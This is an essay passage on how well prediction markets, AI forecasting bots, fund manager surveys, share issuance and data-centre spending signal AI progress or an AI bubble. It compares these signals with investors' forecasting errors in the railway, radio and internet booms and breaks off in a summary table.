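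Forecasters underestimated AI revenue even when they predicted test results accurately. But revenue can grow very fast without showing up in economic statistics. The $100 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached by July equals about 0.3% of American GDP, and some of it came from customers abroad.

### Whether money improves forecasts

None of these scored records compares real-money markets with forecasting platforms on identical AI questions, so they can't show which is more accurate. A fair test would need to use identically worded questions and compare prices and forecasts from the same day. Sarma and colleagues say that the field lacks resolved forecasts for checking calibration.

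The closest comparison between traders and forecasters is Kalshi's 3% price for a Millennium Prize award before 2027 and the 5% chance that leading forecasters gave AI of solving one of the problems in 2026. AI did solve one in 2026, but a prize may not be awarded before 2027, so the two numbers can't be used to judge who forecast better. The P versus NP market suggests that betting real money doesn't improve accuracy much when few traders are paying attention.

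### AI forecasting systems

Companies now sell AI forecasting systems, which usually combine an ordinary model such as Claude or ChatGPT with a program that leads it through a long research process. Cassi AI's system, for example, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and filters the results. Several models then make forecasts, and another examines their reasoning to produce the final number.

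By 2026 the best of these systems were about as good as skilled humans on ordinary questions. Metaculus runs a regular contest between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the bots lost. The bots scored −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025. In spring 2026 they scored −1.25, and Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a 95% range of −4.87 to 2.37, which includes a tie. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for the summer. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

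The results on ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasting questions, are more disputed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically level with superforecasters in July 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replies that the human forecasts date from July 2024, when the superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute accepts that comparisons with the 2024 forecasts become less reliable over time. Metaculus's contest doesn't have this problem because professionals and bots compete in the same season.

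Good Judgment also objects that AI systems may be copying the market. Forecasts by an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. A newer system that the Financial Times tested on Federal Reserve decisions matched the market but didn't beat it. A forecast copied from the market is useful to someone who hasn't seen the price, but it adds no information to the market's forecast.

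Beating casual human forecasters is much easier. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) describes a bot that came 33rd of 1,130 people in Metaculus's spring tournament, but also only 33rd among the 54 who had answered more than three quarters of the questions. Specialised systems have since done better. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August 2026, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the next tournament, including first. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, cautions that this is weaker evidence than a strict head-to-head contest would provide.

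Alexander calls AI a forecasting anomaly because every year the best human forecasters and the best AI systems have underestimated how fast it would advance, though some experts doubt that there is any special problem to explain. De Neufville thinks the AI systems' main advantage is that they can research historical frequencies for almost every part of a question. That works well for an election in Ethiopia, but it helps less in forecasting whether AI will solve a famous mathematical problem, because as of late 2026 it had solved hardly any.

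## Investor surveys, share issuance and company spending as signals

Buying shares or building a data centre costs far more than making a forecast, and people's actions can contradict their words. Owen Lamont's *Bubble Watch, Part 1* gives an example from the technology boom around 2000. More than 80% of finance chiefs said at the time that their own company's shares were undervalued. A company that believes this would normally avoid issuing more shares, yet in December 1999 each of the five largest American companies had more shares outstanding than a year before.

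### What fund managers told Bank of America

Bank of America asks professional fund managers every month what they own and what worries them. In the survey of 6 to 12 November 2026, 169 managers with $461 billion under management answered, according to EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Cut Technology Overweight to 12% Amid AI Spending Concerns* (2026). (Another count, for the survey as a whole, gives 193 managers and $526 billion.)

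Fund managers are "overweight" in technology if it makes up more of their fund than of the index they compare themselves with. Eastmoney's *美银全球基金经理调查：科技股净超配比例现2006年以来最大降幅* (2026) explains that the published figure, the net overweight, is the percentage of managers who are overweight minus the percentage who are underweight. For example, it would be 12% if 40% were overweight, 28% were underweight and the rest matched the index. The net overweight was 12% in November, down from 37% in October, which *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006* (John, 2026) reports was the largest monthly fall since June 2006. One manager in eight, about 21 people, going from overweight to underweight would be enough to cause a drop of 25 points.

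A tail risk is an unlikely event that would do great damage. Managers in the survey name the one they consider the biggest, so when one answer gains share, the others together lose it. Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026) reports that 34% named an AI bubble in November, up from 23% in October, making it the most common answer for the first time since the summer. In September and October the most common answer was a disorderly rise in bond yields, at 31% to 33%, but only 13% named it in November.

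Some of the increase for AI may therefore have come from managers who became less worried about bonds. Suppose a manager saw a 10% chance of a bond crisis and an 8% chance of an AI crash. If their estimate for a bond crisis drops to 5%, their answer changes from bonds to AI, although they are no more worried about AI than before.

| Answer | October 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An AI bubble is the top tail risk | 23% | 34% |
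| A large cloud company will announce a spending cut within six months | 30% | 52% |
| Net overweight in technology | 37% | 12% |
| Net overweight in shares generally | 44% | 41% |
| Average cash holding | 3.9% | 3.6% |

The question about spending cuts concerns hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres. Its answer is the easiest to check, because the six months it covers end in May 2027. But the 52% is also a share of managers, not the probability of a cut. If every manager saw a 55% chance of a cut, all of them could say they expected one.

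A record 38% of managers thought companies were investing too much. Only 16% wanted companies to increase capital spending, the lowest share since May 2020, while 42% preferred stronger balance sheets and 33% preferred payments to shareholders. Yet the managers as a group weren't preparing for a crash. They still held more technology stock than their indexes did and kept very little cash, and hardly any expected a recession.

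Bank of America's strategists use the survey partly as a contrarian signal, buying when managers are very frightened. They thought November's answers showed that euphoria about AI had ended, but didn't show enough fear to justify buying. *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) reports that, according to the bank, the best times to buy technology shares had come when managers were underweight.

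### Whether investors' answers predict returns

*Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns* (Greenwood and Shleifer, 2013) compares six surveys of investors' expectations for the American stock market, covering various periods between 1963 and 2011. Respondents included individual investors, finance chiefs and writers of investment newsletters. Their answers mostly rose and fell together, and when they were optimistic, more money flowed into funds that buy shares. This suggests that the answers reflected what people actually expected.

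Individual investors' expectations in the Gallup survey largely followed past prices. When the market had risen 20% over the previous year, their expected return for the next year was about 2.1 percentage points higher. Their expected return was highest in January 2000, at 14.3%, just before the technology crash, and lowest in February 2009, at 3.9%, just before a long recovery.

If investors' forecasts were right on average, an extra point of expected return would be followed by an extra point of actual return. In the Gallup data, it was followed by a return about two points lower over the next twelve months. Greenwood and Shleifer could rule out the one-for-one relationship, but Shleifer (2019), in *The Return of Survey Expectations*, describes the negative correlation as statistically insignificant. The Gallup series covers only about 15 years and is dominated by two large crashes. There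 is therefore good evidence that investor optimism is a poor reason to expect high returns, but weaker evidence that it predicts low ones. Adam, Matveev and Nagel (2021) cite three other studies in which investors also expected higher returns in good times.

Shleifer describes a similar pattern in individual companies, which may be more relevant to AI. Between 1981 and 2015, shares in the 10% of companies that analysts expected to grow profits fastest over the long term returned an average of 3% in the following year. Shares in the 10% expected to grow profits slowest returned 15%. The first group did contain more companies that went on to grow like Google, but fewer than analysts expected. Investors could similarly overestimate how many AI companies will grow that fast, even if they are right about the technology.

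Another way to measure optimism is to look at what people do in markets. The economists Malcolm Baker and Jeffrey Wurgler built a sentiment index from six measurements, which CXO Advisory lists:

- the volume of trading on the New York Stock Exchange
- the number of companies going public
- how much their shares rise on the first day
- new shares as a proportion of all the new shares and debt that companies issue
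- how much more investors pay for companies that pay dividends than for those that don't
- the discount on closed-end funds, which are funds whose own shares trade on an exchange, often for less than the investments they hold

The first four tend to rise with optimism and the last two tend to fall. A statistical method called principal component analysis then finds the weighted combination that best captures how the six move together. (Some versions leave out trading volume, including the one that Klein and Klein, in *Decomposing The Investor Sentiment*, examine.)

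Baker and Wurgler found that returns tended to be low after high sentiment and high after low sentiment. But this result depends on how researchers measure sentiment. *Sentiment Risk Premia in the Cross Section of Global Equity* uses a different indicator and finds that unusually positive sentiment went with high returns, perhaps because the indicator detects optimism earlier. Sentiment also explained little of the variation in stock returns, from none to 12% in a 2017 review by Guofu Zhou, as summarised by CXO Advisory.

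Widespread talk of an AI bubble is therefore weak evidence that a crash is coming. AI shares had been falling for about five weeks by the time the managers answered in November, so much of their caution may have been a response to the fall. If anything, the research on surveys suggests that returns are better after investors become fearful. But that research was about expected returns on the whole market, and Bank of America's managers were still fairly optimistic about the whole market. AI shares also fell steeply again in the week after the survey closed, so the pattern didn't hold in the short term, even if it holds over a year.

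### Lamont's four signs of a bubble

Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management and a former finance professor, looks for four signs of a bubble:

- overvaluation, meaning prices that are high by historical standards
- bubble beliefs, when many people think that prices are too high but will keep rising
- issuance, when companies sell large amounts of new shares
- inflows, when new money pours into the market

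In January 2026 Lamont saw three of the four signs, all but issuance, and said there was no bubble "yet" (Fortune, 2026). His *Waiting for the IPO wave* had described the market for new listings as "eerily quiet". By June, just before the rocket company SpaceX went public, he was sounding the alarm (Fortune, 2026). In November he saw all four signs and put the chance that American shares were already in an AI bubble at 70% (Lichtenberg, 2026).

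Lamont gives issuance so much weight because he regards companies as the best-informed traders of their own shares. His example is a company that owns 100 carrots worth $1 each and has 100 shares. Enthusiasts bid the share price up to $2. The company sells them 100 new shares for $200 and buys 200 more carrots. It then has 300 carrots and 200 shares, so each share is worth $1.50 in carrots. The old shareholders have gained 50 cents a share at the expense of the enthusiasts.

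The video-game retailer GameStop similarly bought back shares in 2020, when they cost about $4, and sold new ones in 2021, after small investors had driven the price above $300. Lamont also cites research showing that companies that issue shares do much worse than the market over the following years, while those that buy them back do slightly better. He considers issuance the best single predictor of long-term returns. However, most of this evidence compares individual companies, and there have been far fewer waves of issuance across the whole market.

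The other three signs are harder to interpret. Calling shares overvalued raises the joint hypothesis problem, because the judgment depends on a model of what the shares should be worth. Lamont thought the case for overvaluation had become stronger because long-term real interest rates had risen by about a percentage point, but he didn't think prices were absurd. Bubble beliefs are difficult to separate from ordinary worry, since a manager who fears a bubble may be about to sell.

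### Where the $2.4 trillion came from

Lamont calculates that American companies issued $2.4 trillion more in shares than they bought back over the twelve months to 12 November 2026. SpaceX's listing in June accounts for $2.2 trillion of this.

| Twelve months to | Net issuance |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | −$397 billion |
| November 2025 | −$69 billion |
| November 2026, without SpaceX | $192 billion |
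| November 2026, with SpaceX | $2.4 trillion |

A company adds its whole value to the stock market when it lists, even if it sells few of its shares to the public. Cambridge Associates wrote that SpaceX was expected to raise less than 5% of a targeted value of $1.75 trillion, which is at most $88 billion. Counting only that amount would reduce the total from $2.4 trillion to about $280 billion. The larger figure is better for studying the listed market's growth, but the smaller one is a better measure of how much insiders chose to sell. Owners who keep their shares haven't yet acted on any belief that the price is too high.

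Lamont puts net issuance at 3.1% of the market's value, below the peaks of 1999–2000 and 2021. This implies a market worth about $77 trillion, so without SpaceX the figure would be about 0.25%. Lamont accepts that one company's issuance isn't a wave, but argues that when a handful of companies make up so much of the market, a wave might be just as concentrated.

The change was also more gradual than the move from "not yet" to 70% suggests. Excluding SpaceX, net issuance rose by $589 billion over two years. Of that increase, $328 billion had come by November 2025, before Lamont said there was no bubble yet.

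Most companies weren't selling shares, either. The "Magnificent Seven" technology companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) went from buying back a net $144 billion of shares in the year to November 2024 to issuing a net $276 billion in the latest year. That is more than the whole market's $192 billion, so all other companies apart from SpaceX must together have bought back a net $84 billion. The $276 billion is not necessarily all money raised from investors, because Lamont's usual measure of issuance is the change in the number of shares, and that number also rises when a company uses its own shares to pay employees or buy another company.

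Axios' *SpaceX's arrival heralds a wave of new stock* (2026) reported that companies had issued more shares in one recent quarter than in any other on Federal Reserve records going back to 1996, except in early 2021. Only the first quarter of 2000 came close. Goldman Sachs analysts predicted that record issuance would not end the rise in share prices in 2026. By 20 November the Nasdaq had lost all its gains for the year, though share issuance was only one of many possible reasons.

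### Expensive shares or expensive data centres

Lamont offers two explanations for the new shares. Executives may think their shares are overpriced, or their companies may need money to build data centres. When Lichtenberg asked which he favoured, Lamont said he wasn't sure and that it could be both.

The companies' plans support the second explanation. Meta said it would raise nearly $98 billion from shares to pay for its AI spending. The net buybacks elsewhere in the market also fit this explanation, since most companies aren't building data centres, but they would fit equally well if only AI shares were overpriced.

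A company that needs money can borrow it instead of selling shares, so the need alone doesn't explain a share sale. Suppose a company has 10 billion shares that trade at $100, and its executives think each is worth $120. If they sell $98 billion of shares at $100, their estimate of each share's value drops to about $118.20, which costs existing shareholders $18 billion. Borrowing the money for ten years at an interest rate one percentage point higher than usual would cost them only about $10 billion extra. Executives who thought their shares were that underpriced would therefore borrow. Executives who sell shares show that they don't think the price is far too low, though they may well think it is fair.

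They might also have borrowed as much as they comfortably could. In the November survey, 38% of fund managers said hyperscalers' bonds were the most likely source of a credit event, such as a default, and 30% said private credit. A company that worries about its lenders may sell shares even at a price it considers slightly low.

Firmus Grid, AirTrunk and others delayed or withdrew listings in October, which is some evidence that price mattered too. These companies presumably had good uses for the money, and a company that cared only about paying for construction would have accepted a lower price. But they may not have found enough buyers at any reasonable price.

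Lamont named some events that would make him certain of a bubble, including a successful Anthropic listing and a wave of smaller listings, at about five a week. Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day of trading, the day after Lichtenberg's article appeared. They fell the next day but remained above the offering price. There was little sign of the wave of smaller listings in November.

### What company spending reveals

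Spending on data centres could be a forecast of AI progress. Sarma and colleagues call this the market weight signal. They note that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta planned to invest more than $300 billion in AI infrastructure in 2025. In the AI boom of the 1980s, the most ambitious project, a database of common-sense knowledge called Cyc, received about $500 million over a decade. Comparing one project with the budgets of four companies exaggerates the difference, but spending in every earlier AI boom was far below the current level. Companies that risk this much money presumably believe in the technology more than those that only issue optimistic press releases.

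Sarma and colleagues also caution that the biggest spenders often make the boldest predictions, so their spending isn't independent confirmation of what they say. They add that these companies have enormous amounts of money and few equally attractive places to put it, and may be afraid of falling behind a rival.

A made-up example shows how much rivalry can matter. Two cloud companies are each deciding whether to spend $100 billion on data centres. If AI succeeds commercially, the data centres will bring in $400 billion, which the companies will split if both build. If only one builds, it will collect the full $400 billion and take $400 billion of the other's existing business. If AI fails, the data centres will be worthless. Both companies put the chance of success at 20%.

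If its rival builds, a company expects to lose $60 billion by building (0.2 × $200 billion − $100 billion) and $80 billion by staying out (0.2 × $400 billion). If its rival stays out, it expects to gain $60 billion by building (0.2 × $800 billion − $100 billion). So each company does better by building, regardless of what the other does, but when both build, both expect to lose money. If the rival is certain to build, building is the better choice when the chance of success is above about 17%. Without an existing business to lose, the chance would have to be above 50%.

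The two companies' $200 billion in spending would therefore be evidence that they take AI seriously, but not that they think success is likely. It would be even weaker evidence about transformative AI, because a company that expects to rent out its chips profitably for four years can recover their cost without any view about what AI will be able to do in 2035.

Spending may also reflect recent profits more than insight into the future. Shleifer reports that finance chiefs' investment plans closely follow their forecasts of their companies' profits, and that those forecasts are too optimistic when past profits have been high. AI revenue grew extremely fast in 2025 and 2026, so one would expect overly optimistic forecasts in those years.

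Selling shares to pay for data centres makes the companies' beliefs harder to infer. If Meta's executives were sure AI would make the company far more valuable than investors realised, they would have a strong reason not to sell new shares, because the buyers would get part of the gains. But executives who were very confident about AI might still sell if they thought the share price already reflected those gains.

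A spending cut would be just as hard to interpret. If a hyperscaler announces one by May 2027, the majority of fund managers will have predicted it correctly, but the cause could be doubts about what AI can do, or it could be local bans on data centres, costly borrowing or more efficient chips.

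## How accurate investors were in earlier technology booms

Nobody can yet say whether AI companies are spending too much on data centres. Earlier technology booms are easier to judge because construction has finished and the financial results are available. Investors in those booms could be right that a technology would spread but wrong about how much money it would make. Those who were right about both could still lose money by paying too much for shares.

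### Railway forecasts that nearly came true

Britain had a large railway boom in the mid-1830s and a much larger one, the Railway Mania, in the 1840s. Promoters needed Parliament's approval for each line and had to show that it would attract enough traffic. They hired "traffic takers", who usually counted the coaches on the roads day and night for two weeks. The traffic takers then assumed that twice as many people would travel by rail, at about two pence a mile. They generally assumed no increase in goods traffic.

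*Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) compares these forecasts with results, using figures the historian M. C. Reed compiled for six lines.

| | Forecast in 1836 | Result in 1843 | Result as a share of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction cost | £5.69 million | £11.60 million | 204% |
| Yearly revenue | £1.05 million | £0.84 million | 80% |
| Yearly profit | £0.59 million | £0.52 million | 89% |
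| Profit as a share of cost | 10.3% | 4.5% | |

Railway revenue was a fifth below forecast in 1843, but it probably grew by at least 15% over the next two years, to within 10% of the forecast. That is remarkably accurate for a new technology, though luck helped. On the Edinburgh and Glasgow line, 50% more passengers travelled in the first half of 1843 than the traffic takers had forecast, but they paid 35% less per mile and their trips were 20% shorter. Together, these figures imply passenger revenue of 78% of the forecast (1.5 × 0.65 × 0.8). By 1844–45, the line's total revenue was only 7% below forecast.

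The forecasts of construction costs were much worse. The six lines cost twice as much as planned, so the people who paid for them earned less than half the return they had expected. Still, railway dividends averaged 5% to 6% by the mid-1840s, and several lines paid 10%. Many people concluded that investors had lost confidence too early when the first boom collapsed in 1837.

### What the Railway Mania got wrong

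The success of the 1830s lines misled the next set of investors. They knew that passenger numbers had beaten the forecasts but didn't notice that revenue hadn't, so they treated the traffic takers' new forecasts as a safe minimum.

Investors in Britain's railway mania were right that railways would spread, but they greatly overestimated how quickly. Enthusiasts expected Britain to have 20,000 to 30,000 miles of railway by 1850 or 1851. *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) gives the actual length in 1850 as 6,621 miles. The network didn't reach about 24,000 miles until the early 1920s.

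Profits were also far lower than promised. Promoters expected the lines that Parliament approved in 1845 to cost £40.9 million and earn £2.85 million a year, a return of 7%. At a typical planned cost of £20,000 a mile, that return required annual revenue of about £2,280 a mile, with running costs taking 39% of it. But the new lines cost 50% to 100% more than planned, and their annual revenue was mostly £1,000 to £1,500 a mile. At the middle of both ranges, with running costs at 40% of revenue, a mile of track cost £35,000 and made a profit of £750 a year, a return of 2.1%.

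The errors in the cost and revenue forecasts reduced returns by about the same amount. If only the cost forecasts had been wrong, the return would have been about 4.0%, and if only the revenue forecasts had been wrong, about 3.8%. The East Anglian Railway was one of the more extreme cases, although its land was flat and cheap. Its promoters planned to spend £8,786 a mile and take in £1,070 a year. They spent £18,342, and by 1855 the line was taking in £687.

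Revenue was low partly because investors expected most passengers to travel the full length of a line, so they paid for direct routes between distant cities and for branches to feed them. The average trip was only 15 miles. The best routes also seem to have been authorised first. A shareholders' committee that examined the accounts of the York and North Midland Railway found that lines authorised before 1845 earned 7.65% after interest, compared with 4.15% for those authorised in 1845 and 0.07% for those authorised in 1846.

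Odlyzko argues that false accounts hid the railways' poor returns for a while but didn't cause them. Popular histories often blame the poor returns on fraud, especially by the railway promoter George Hudson.

Many railway investors hoped for more than the 7% that promoters told Parliament to expect. Odlyzko thinks they had in mind dividends of about 10% on a network costing £400 million. Those dividends would require £40 million of profit a year, or about £67 million of revenue if running costs were 40% of revenue. Odlyzko himself estimates that investors implicitly expected revenue of £60 million by 1850 or 1852, ten times the railways' revenue in 1845. Actual revenue in 1852 was £15 million.

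Odlyzko thinks shareholders would have been pretty happy with £30 million, and actual revenue was half that. This is a fairer measure of their mistake than the fourfold overestimate implied by the £60 million figure, which nobody published at the time. That figure also assumes a network about three times as long as the one companies had built by then.

Railway revenue eventually exceeded all these hopes, reaching £109.4 million in 1905. This did little for people who had bought shares in 1845, because at an interest rate of 5%, a pound that arrives 30 years late is worth only 23 pence, and much of the later revenue came from lines that other investors had paid for.

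Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, calculated what shareholders earned on railways already running in 1843. With dividends included, their shares gained 90% between January 1843 and the peak in August 1845, then lost 44% by the end of 1850. Over the eight years they returned 7%, while a sample of other large companies, such as banks, canals and insurers, returned 57%.

### Whether railway investors were irrational

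Odlyzko considers the Railway Mania a clear case of an inefficient market, because investors could have found their mistake with simple arithmetic. Revenue of £60 million would have been more than 10% of GDP and about as much as the country paid in taxes. Newspapers printed the figures investors needed, and many warnings. Hardly anyone did the calculation, partly because both sides argued over whether the country could afford to build the lines rather than who would use them.

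Campbell thinks investors were short-sighted but not irrational. Dividends on the established railways rose from 4.4% of the shares' face value in early 1843 to 7.3% in July 1847, then fell to 2.9% by the end of 1850. Share prices peaked almost two years before dividends did, which suggests that investors were looking ahead, though not very far.

To test this, Campbell compared railway shares with other shares in each of 417 weeks. A share with a low dividend relative to its price looks expensive, but the price may be fair if the dividend is about to rise. Without an allowance for future dividends, railway shares were significantly overpriced in 80 weeks. That number fell to zero with an allowance for actual dividend changes over the next two years, but was 41 when the allowance covered six years.

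This is good evidence that investors compared railways sensibly with other companies over the short term, but much weaker evidence that they valued railways accurately. Annual dividends were about 4% of the share price, so two years of dividends made up only about 8% of what a buyer paid. The rest depended on later years, which investors had misjudged. The test also leaves out the new lines, which did not yet pay dividends and turned out worst. However, Campbell shows that investors valued the new lines less highly, relative to the money put into them, than the established lines that paid dividends.

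Campbell adds that nobody could have foreseen the potato blight of 1845 or how severe the slump of the late 1840s would be. That reasonably excuses investors for part of their losses. The overbuilding is harder to excuse, because anyone could have added up the lines Parliament had approved.

Inexperience doesn't explain the mistake either. In *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, Campbell and Turner examined extensive investor records and found very few naive investors. Railway insiders invested large sums and did no better than other experienced investors. In *‘The Greatest Bubble in History’*, Campbell and Turner (2010) also found little evidence that railway share prices fell because wide adoption made the technology's risks harder to avoid. Pástor and Veronesi (2007) proposed that explanation for such patterns in *Technological Revolutions and Stock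 Prices*.

### Radio and patents in the 1920s

Investors in the 1920s were right that radio would become important, and by 1940 more than four in five American homes had a radio set. It was much less clear who would make money from the technology. Department stores ran stations to attract shoppers, and the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) started broadcasting to sell its radio sets. Dozens of independent stations and manufacturers also entered the business.

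RCA was the leading radio company, but its shares were a terrible investment for anyone who bought at the peak. Goldfarb and Kirsch's *Bubbles and Crashes* reports that the price rose from $43 in January 1926 to $568 in September 1929, then fell 97% to $15 in 1932. Even counting dividends, those buyers didn't break even until the 1960s. By then RCA earned most of its money from television, so the recovery was due largely to a technology other than radio.

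RCA is an extreme case, however, and some evidence suggests that investors in the 1920s could tell good technology from bad. *Does Innovation Cause Stock Market Runups?* (Nicholas, 2008) studied how the stock market valued companies' patentable inventions between 1910 and 1939. Investors valued these inventions much more highly in the 1920s than in the 1910s, and they responded to the inventions' quality. The 1929 crash didn't significantly change the value of inventions relative to physical assets such as factories.

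Nicholas's result is strong evidence that investors hadn't overvalued technology in particular. If they had, we would expect the crash to have reduced the value of inventions more than the value of factories. But the result compares one part of a company's value with another. If patents and factories both lose 80% of their value, their relative value stays the same, so the result doesn't show that share prices were right in 1929.

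Bruner and Miller (2019) report in *The Great Crash of 1929* that recent research attributes the boom to real changes in industry, with any bubble limited in time, breadth and impact. They also name changes in public policy and the start of a recession as causes of the reversal. If this is right, shareholders lost money mainly because of events after the boom, and their view of the technology may have been sound.

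### Internet traffic and the fibre laid for it

The internet boom involved a more obvious forecasting mistake. In 2000, executives at the telecoms company WorldCom were still saying in talks that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. At that rate, it would grow about 2,000-fold in three years. Traffic was actually doubling roughly every year, which is still extremely fast but amounts to only eightfold growth over the same period.

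Companies spent around $100 billion on new long-distance fibre networks in the United States, and mobile operators spent a similar amount on European 3G licences. Odlyzko calls both disasters for investors and considers the fibre mistake even more glaring than the railway one. In both the 1840s and the 1990s, investors put money into infrastructure without checking how much people would use it.

Investors in internet companies made a different mistake. In February 2000 they valued the online toy shop eToys at $7.7 billion, 35% more than Toys "R" Us, the largest traditional toy retailer. Toys "R" Us had earned $376 million in 1999 and took in as much revenue in a day as eToys did all year. To justify its value at the same price per dollar of profit, eToys would have needed to earn about $508 million a year. It was losing money, and it closed in March 2001.

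The founder of eToys was right that people would buy toys online, but investors mistakenly expected eToys to profit from it. The same kind of optimism can make a whole industry overvalued. Suppose ten companies compete for a market that will be worth $100 billion to a single winner. If each company's shareholders give it a 20% chance of winning, the ten companies will together be valued at $200 billion, twice what the winner will be worth. Investors who expect a company to lose may simply not buy its shares, in which case their doubts don't affect the price.

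*Bubbles and the Value of Innovation* (Haddad, Ho and Loualiche, 2022) found signs of this in data on more than a million patents. During bubbles, an invention raised its creator's share price by 40% more than later results justified. Competitors' share prices hardly moved, even though their profits suffered. Suppose an invention is worth $100 million to one company and costs its rivals $60 million, so the industry gains $40 million. If investors add $140 million to the inventor's value and subtract nothing from its rivals', they overstate the industry's gain by $100 million.

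This doesn't contradict Nicholas, because investors may recognise which inventions are better and still pay too much for them. The 40% is an average across bubbles, so it can't be used to correct share prices in any particular boom.

### Analysts' forecasts of the next Google

Stock analysts make a related mistake when they forecast how fast profits will grow over the next several years. Shleifer's figures on these forecasts come from a study by Bordalo, Gennaioli, La Porta and Shleifer, which found that analysts put too much weight on recent fast growth. They later had to lower many of their highest forecasts, and the shares of those companies did poorly.

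Analysts overestimated how many companies would grow like Google, and a small error in that probability can cause a large error in the price. Suppose a company will be worth $100 billion if it becomes another Google and $2 billion if it doesn't. It is worth $11.8 billion if its chance of success is 10%, and $21.6 billion if the chance is 20%. An investor who believes an analyst's estimate of 20% when the true chance is 10% will pay almost twice what the company is worth.

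When each company has only a small chance of success, most will disappoint even if investors forecast that chance correctly. It takes many companies to tell a 10% chance from a 20% chance. With ten companies, a true chance of 10% produces no successes about 35% of the time, and a true chance of 20% produces none about 11% of the time. Investors in a new industry rarely have enough examples to tell which chance is correct.

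### A surviving company bought at the peak

The Nasdaq Composite index rose from 1,005 in August 1995 to 5,132 in March 2000, then fell 77% by September 2002. According to Goldfarb and Kirsch, it did not regain its peak, adjusted for inflation, until January 2018. The index includes companies that failed and others that joined later, so it doesn't measure the return to an investor who chose a company that survived.

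Cisco, which makes equipment that directs internet traffic, was one of the strongest survivors. Its shares closed at $80.06 on 27 March 2000. It earned 36 cents a share in the financial year that ended that July, so buyers at the peak paid about 222 times a year's profit. In its 2025 financial year, Cisco earned $2.55 a share, roughly seven times as much, or growth of about 8% a year for 25 years.

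Yet the shares didn't close above their old peak until December 2025. They then cost about 31 times a year's profit, or roughly a seventh of what investors had paid for each dollar of profit in 2000. Profit per share had risen sevenfold and the price of a dollar of profit had fallen by the same factor, so a buyer at the peak had only just got their money back. (Dividends, which Cisco began to pay in 2011, make the wait a few years shorter, and inflation makes it longer.)

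The number of years needed to break even without dividends is

*n* = ln(*M*₀/*M*₁) / ln(1 + *g*)

Here *M*₀ is the price paid as a multiple of yearly profit, *M*₁ is the multiple at which the shares later trade, and *g* is the yearly growth in profit per share. For Cisco, *M*₀ is 222 and *M*₁ is 31.

| Growth of profit per share | Years to break even |
|---|---|
| 8% a year | 26 |
| 15% a year | 14 |
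| 25% a year | 9 |

Even if Cisco's profits had grown by 25% a year for nine years, someone who bought its shares at the peak in March 2000 would have made nothing. That buyer could have been right that internet use would grow enormously and that Cisco would still be large and profitable 25 years later.

### Technologies without a famous crash

Railways, RCA and internet companies appear in histories of finance because their shares crashed, so it is hard to learn from them how booms usually end or what causes crashes. Goldfarb and Kirsch compare the problem to studying only racehorses that won the Triple Crown. Learning that most of the winners ate a lot of oats would not help a trainer unless the losers ate something else.

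The same mistake is easy to make with technologies. Suppose 40 new technologies cause great excitement and 10 of them end in a crash. Someone who reads only about those 10 will find excitement every time and may take it as a sign of a coming crash, even though the other 30 didn't crash.

Goldfarb and Kirsch therefore started with a list of 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970 and asked which had produced a boom and bust. They then tried their explanation on 30 more recent technologies, including the internet, keyhole surgery and liquid crystal displays. Some innovations went with speculation and others, such as polyester and the laser, did not. They conclude that bubbles are more likely when

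- nobody knows who will profit from the technology or how
- investors can buy shares in companies that depend almost entirely on it
- it makes a good story
- many inexperienced people are investing

The last two factors are less informative than they look, because Goldfarb and Kirsch call a boom and bust a bubble only if many novices entered the market and popular stories accompanied it. To some extent, then, these factors predict bubbles by definition. Campbell and Turner also counted very few naive investors in the Railway Mania, which came before the period Goldfarb and Kirsch studied. The comparison is more reliable for the other two factors, which aren't part of the definition.

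Electric lighting shows why the way shares are traded matters. In the early 1880s, investors in both Cleveland and London could back Charles Brush's arc lamps. In Cleveland, a small group of wealthy businessmen provided the money and mostly kept their shares, so few were traded. In London, the stock exchange listed small companies and buyers had up to two weeks to pay. The British electrical companies registered in the first five months of 1882 had a total authorised capital of £9 million, and the boom collapsed that spring.

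Londoners and Clevelanders were investing in the same invention, so the quality of the technology can't explain why London had a boom and Cleveland didn't. Nor does the calm in Cleveland show that its investors forecast better, because if few people can trade a company's shares, there may be no market price by which to judge whether they were wrong.

Investors have also set prices that were too low. In mid-1879, three years after Alexander Graham Bell demonstrated the telephone, his company could get only $50 for shares with a face value of $100. Within months, the company settled a dispute with Western Union, the leading telegraph company, which agreed to stay out of the telephone business. The last shares of the same issue then sold for $600. The low price had been reasonable if investors thought Western Union might win, so it was partly a judgement about competition, not only about the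 telephone. The people who paid $600 probably waited some time for a profit.

Experts have misjudged technologies by much wider margins than that. In the early 1980s the consultancy McKinsey predicted that the United States would have 800,000 mobile phone subscribers by 2000, but it had more than 100 million. The economist Paul Krugman predicted in 1998 that the internet would matter no more to the economy than the fax machine. Odlyzko also recalls that until Google went public, it wasn't clear that the company had a workable business plan. Yahoo thought search so unimportant that it paid other companies to provide it.

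These are forecasts by experts and companies, not share prices, and Odlyzko picked them because they were striking. Like the famous crashes, they are a selected sample, but one that favors underestimates. They still show that people greatly underestimated some uses of the internet in the same years that investors overpaid for others.

### How large the errors were

The table puts the booms side by side. The figures measure different things, so they can't be averaged.

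| Boom | Spread of the technology | Revenue and profit | Shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways, 1830s | Larger passenger numbers than forecast | 4.5% return on cost in 1843, against 10.3% forecast | Dividends of 5% to 6% by the mid-1840s |
| Railways, 1840s | 6,621 miles in 1850, against at least 20,000 expected | About 2% return on new lines, against 7% forecast | −44% on established lines, August 1845 to 1850 |
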